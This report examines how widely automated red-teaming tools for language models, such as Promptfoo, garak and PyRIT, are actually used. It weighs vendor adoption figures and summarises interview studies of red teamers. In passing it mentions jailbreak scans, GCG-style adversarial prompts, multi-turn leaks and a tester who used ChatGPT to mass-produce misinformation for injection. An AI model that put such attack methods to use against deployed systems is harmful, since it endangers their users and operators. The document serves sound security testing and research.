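When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, it said that over 25% of Fortune 500 companies (more than 125) trusted the firm's tools. The Next Web's article on the purchase, *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, gives the number as "30-plus", or about 6%.

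The lower figure is older. Further down, The Next Web dates it to Promptfoo's funding round of July 2025. The founders made two sets of claims about eight months apart:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 125,000 use the free framework | Over 350,000 have used it, and 130,000 are active each month |
| Fortune 500 companies | More than 30 | More than 25%, or over 125 |
| What the companies do | Run the platform "in production" | Have teams that "rely on it" |

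The wording of Promptfoo's company count changed between 2025 and 2026, as did the number. In *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), Webster and D'Angelo counted companies that ran the firm's platform as part of their regular work, which The Next Web takes to mean the commercial product. In 2026, they counted companies where at least some teams relied on Promptfoo. A company where five developers use the free version could qualify under the later wording but not the earlier one.

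The two figures are compatible, since Promptfoo may have had about 30 large companies on its commercial platform in mid-2025 and users of some kind at more than 125 by March 2026. Part of the increase is probably real growth. Some may come from a looser definition of which companies count, because the number of companies rose more than fourfold while the number of developers rose less than threefold.

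Even the growth in developers is uncertain. The total nearly tripled if the 125,000 reported for 2025 included everyone who had ever tried the tool, but it hardly changed if that figure counted only active users, of whom there were 130,000 in March 2026. Two announcements of the same funding round also give different figures for 2025. *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), from Insight Partners, the round's lead investor, gives over 100,000 developers.

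All these numbers come from Promptfoo, its investor or its buyer, and neither announcement from March 2026 explains how the company counted. They are good evidence that many developers at large companies have used Promptfoo, but much weaker evidence that they use it for security testing, because a team that uses it only to compare two prompts still counts as a user. The 2025 figure of 30 is a better measure of regular use by large companies, though it probably describes the paid platform and not the free toolkit.

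### New owners and the free code

Promptfoo's code has stayed free since OpenAI bought the company. On GitHub, Promptfoo now describes the tool as part of OpenAI and open source under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, so OpenAI cannot take back versions already published, but it could stop publishing new ones or keep new features for paying customers. Promptfoo released a new version on 25 October 2026, and developers were still changing the code on 9 November.

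However, Promptfoo's open-source edition is free only up to 10,000 probes a month, according to Agent Security Index. The example configuration above had 160 tests, 40 of which could become conversations of ten messages each. If Promptfoo counts each conversation as one probe, a team could run the whole set 62 times a month. If it counts every message, the set uses up to 520 probes and the team could run it 19 times. Either would be enough for a small team that releases software once a week, but a company with 100 applications would soon reach the limit.

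*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of tools for automated penetration testing, treats Promptfoo's new ownership as a question of neutrality. The review rates the friction a team can expect from each tool on four scales, from 0 to 4. The reviewers found Promptfoo easy to set up and expected the most trouble from the organisation around it, giving it 1 for engineering, 3 for organisation, 1 for legal matters and 2 for maintenance. Its average is 1.75, compared with 1.25 for sqlmap, a free program that attacks databases. They based Promptfoo's rating on the monthly limit, the change of owner and a large overlap with PyRIT's attacks. The scores are the reviewers' own judgement for one project.

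A company comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's has reason to care who owns the test, because OpenAI could benefit from tests that its own models pass easily. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has changed the tests in this way, and outsiders can inspect the published code for such a change. Webster and D'Angelo have also promised to keep supporting models from many suppliers. A cautious buyer can also run garak, though its main backer, NVIDIA, sells AI products too, as does Microsoft, which makes PyRIT.

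A more likely problem is that OpenAI will put its best work into the product it sells. OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation page recommends Promptfoo to people who want open-source software and offers enterprises a separate managed service with more support for coordination, review and reporting. Large companies need those features, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to leave them out of the free version.

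The security company CrowdStrike has signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode, Otto (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. CrowdStrike expects to complete the deal in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year and to offer Dreadnode's testing through its Falcon platform. Many security teams already use Falcon, so the purchase could bring automated attacks on models to testers who would never have looked for them on GitHub. Otto doesn't mention what will happen to the code Dreadnode has published, so teams that depend on it have reason to keep a copy of the version they use, along with its licence.

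### Products, guides and government test software

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent lets developers on its Azure platform run PyRIT's attacks without setting up PyRIT themselves. This removes some of the work that discouraged people from using Counterfit.

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, teaches its customers to use garak. Its tutorial *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) begins with an imaginary team that has just released an internal chatbot. The security team asks whether anyone has tested it for jailbreaks, and the developers have to look the word up. The tutorial shows them how to run a first scan on hardware they already own. Red Hat evidently expected some readers to be complete beginners in September 2026, although garak came out in 2023. In the story, the security team leaves the scan to the developers, who run it only after people are already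 using the chatbot.

Security teams also take their methods from published guides. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. It divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the parts an attacker can reach, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting, and remediation. A scanner helps mostly with exploitation. Its logs can also support the report, since the manual emphasises findings that others can reproduce. People have to do most of the planning and decide how much harm a successful attack would cause.

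MITRE's ATLAS catalogue mentions the older libraries CleverHans, Foolbox and ART as software that an attacker could obtain and use. It includes them as a warning, without reporting that criminals use them.

US government testing work also uses ART. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, paid for some of ART's development through GARD, a programme on protecting machine learning from deception. NIST's Dioptra, a platform for running repeatable tests on models, uses ART's attacks in its example experiments. The defence department's test programme has its own extension of ART, called HEART. Much of this work concerns image classifiers and object detectors, which a prompt scanner can't test. Government support may help explain why ART is better maintained than CleverHans. Government testers also have the software available as a result, but they don't necessarily run it on every system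 they approve.

### What company red teams say

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The researchers found them through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then through referrals. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions. The other 15 participants worked in several kinds of organisation:

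| Where they worked | Participants |
|---|---|
| Technology companies, testing their own products | 6 |
| Outside testing firms | 2 |
| Government projects | 2 |
| Universities | 5 |

Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. At least six of those 11 worked for companies or on government projects, since only five of the 15 were university researchers. The 11 complained that the tools didn't fit their needs, performed poorly or gave inaccurate results. One red teamer at a social media company said people still had to review some content by hand because the tools couldn't judge it correctly.

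These answers suggest that distrust of automation is common, but they can't establish how common. Even if the 15 participants had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 92%. The participants were also young, averaging 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers asked about automated tools in general, so the result doesn't measure how many people had tried garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo and rejected them.

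#### Tests that a general scanner doesn't contain

One participant, an outside expert, tested a government chatbot with a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms compiled by public agencies and firms that monitor the internet. The expert's team wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list and checked the comments that an AI system generated under users' posts.

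A general scanner doesn't come with such a list, so these teams could not have answered their question with a default scan. Part of the job would still be easy to automate, because a program can reliably check whether a known term appears in a reply, and PyRIT lets users supply their own prompts and scorers. But somebody on the team would have to know about these options and have time to set them up.

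A red teamer at a testing firm needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to put into a system, but could find only a few good examples online. He used ChatGPT to rewrite each one in many ways, and his colleagues adopted the idea. PyRIT can also use a language model to reword prompts, but the team got the same benefit from a general chatbot it already knew how to use.

A university researcher in Ren and colleagues' study used optimisation algorithms to generate hostile prompts, much as GCG does, when he had access to a model's internals. The company employees they quote describe more practical work, such as planning test scenarios, flooding an application with difficult requests and capturing the data it sent. Counting them all as "red teamers" would make advanced attacks look more common in companies than this study suggests.

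#### Findings that nobody wants

Participants described some problems that better software would not solve. Eleven said testing usually began only after the developers had built the product, when changes were expensive. Four described tests just before the product's public release. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the *blue team*, who defend the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

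Managers sometimes discouraged the testers from succeeding. On the fifth day of one exercise, a participant's boss hinted that letting the blue team win would avoid trouble later. In a test of weather-forecasting software, managers enjoyed the red team's fake weather disasters and considered using them for publicity. When the team later got into the underlying systems and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data, the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

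An automated scan could make such a conflict worse. If a scanner reports 200 successful attacks a week before a launch, the developers have no time to fix them all, and the manager has a written record that the company knew about them. A manager who mainly wants the product to pass therefore has a reason not to run the scan. An engineer at an online retailer described a similar attitude to regulation. She said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to concentrate on the least compliant company.

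Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools could also help red teamers defend their findings by presenting them in terms the organisation values. A log with 40 successes in 200 attempts is harder to dismiss than one tester's opinion. The detectors would need to be accurate, because developers who find that the first three logged successes are refusals will have a good excuse to ignore the rest.

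The study took place only in China, under that country's rules about forbidden content, and most participants looked for harmful text more than for security weaknesses. The two people at outside testing firms came closest to ordinary penetration testers. The participants' answers may not apply to a bank's security team in London or New York. The pressure to test late and find little isn't unique to China, though. The practitioners Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing website also lacked time for testing, and their clients didn't ask for it.

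### Why researchers depend on automation

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The researchers also excluded anyone whose work concerned security exploits. The study therefore covers people who produce the prompts for attack tools, not the security teams that might use those tools.

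These participants relied on automatic detectors because they had too many replies to read. One had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations with AI systems. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take more than eight years of full-time work. By contrast, a red team that checks one product before its release can read a few hundred replies itself and reject a tool that judges them badly.

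Researchers knew that the detectors made mistakes. One participant used three: a search for harmful words, a published method that includes a judge model, and an evaluator he wrote himself. He expected the simple word search to give many false results and hoped the other two would compensate. That works only if the detectors make different mistakes. If all three classify a fictional recipe as a real one, their agreement will make the tester more confident in a wrong answer.

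The study also helps explain why packaged prompts may not suit a company's application. Ten participants had reused existing collections, and they usually adopted the collections' definitions of harm as well. Some found that a collection contained many versions of the same request, so it tested less than its size suggested, as with garak's 26 GCG prompts.

Nineteen of the 22 participants had studied only single messages. A scanner that uses their prompts can't find weaknesses that appear only after several turns, such as Clawith's leak on the fifth message. None of the 22 had worked on this kind of testing with experts from outside computer science, though it can take a chemist to tell whether a model's instructions for making a poison are dangerous or useless.

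A university researcher in the Chinese study said that a good tool should adapt to its context, and that experts from many fields should supply the examples used to train it. Promptfoo is meant to adapt to context by writing tests from a description of the application. It can't tailor those tests to the facts a particular clinic or bank considers secret unless somebody there includes them in the description.

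### Records of actual tests

The clearest case of regular use is still Microsoft, which wrote its own tool. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft describes PyRIT as part of its red team's everyday work, as Counterfit was before it. Microsoft has specialists who can repair or extend the software whenever a test needs it, so its experience is a poor guide to what an ordinary security team would do.

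Some public results come from outside the companies that make the tools. AVID's database, for example, includes garak scans, which are better evidence of use than GitHub star counts because they record actual runs. However, the scans cover models on their own, not the applications that security teams have to assess.

Penetration-test reports could show whether outside testers use garak or PyRIT on real applications, but clients normally keep these reports confidential because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. Published reports may also be untypical, since a company is more willing to release one that makes it look good. A testing firm could avoid both problems by publishing yearly totals without naming clients. It could report how many AI systems it tested, how often it used each toolkit, and how many confirmed weaknesses came from the toolkit and how many from manual work.

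A survey could measure use more directly if it asked security teams whether they had run a named toolkit against one of their company's systems in the past year. Most of the earlier surveys and interviews reached people who build models, and they may not know what the security team does. To estimate the share of teams to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the survey would need

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

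randomly chosen teams. It should also ask how often they ran the tool and what they changed as a result. A team that tried garak once on a quiet afternoon and a team that stops a release when a scan finds a serious weakness would both answer "yes" to the first question.
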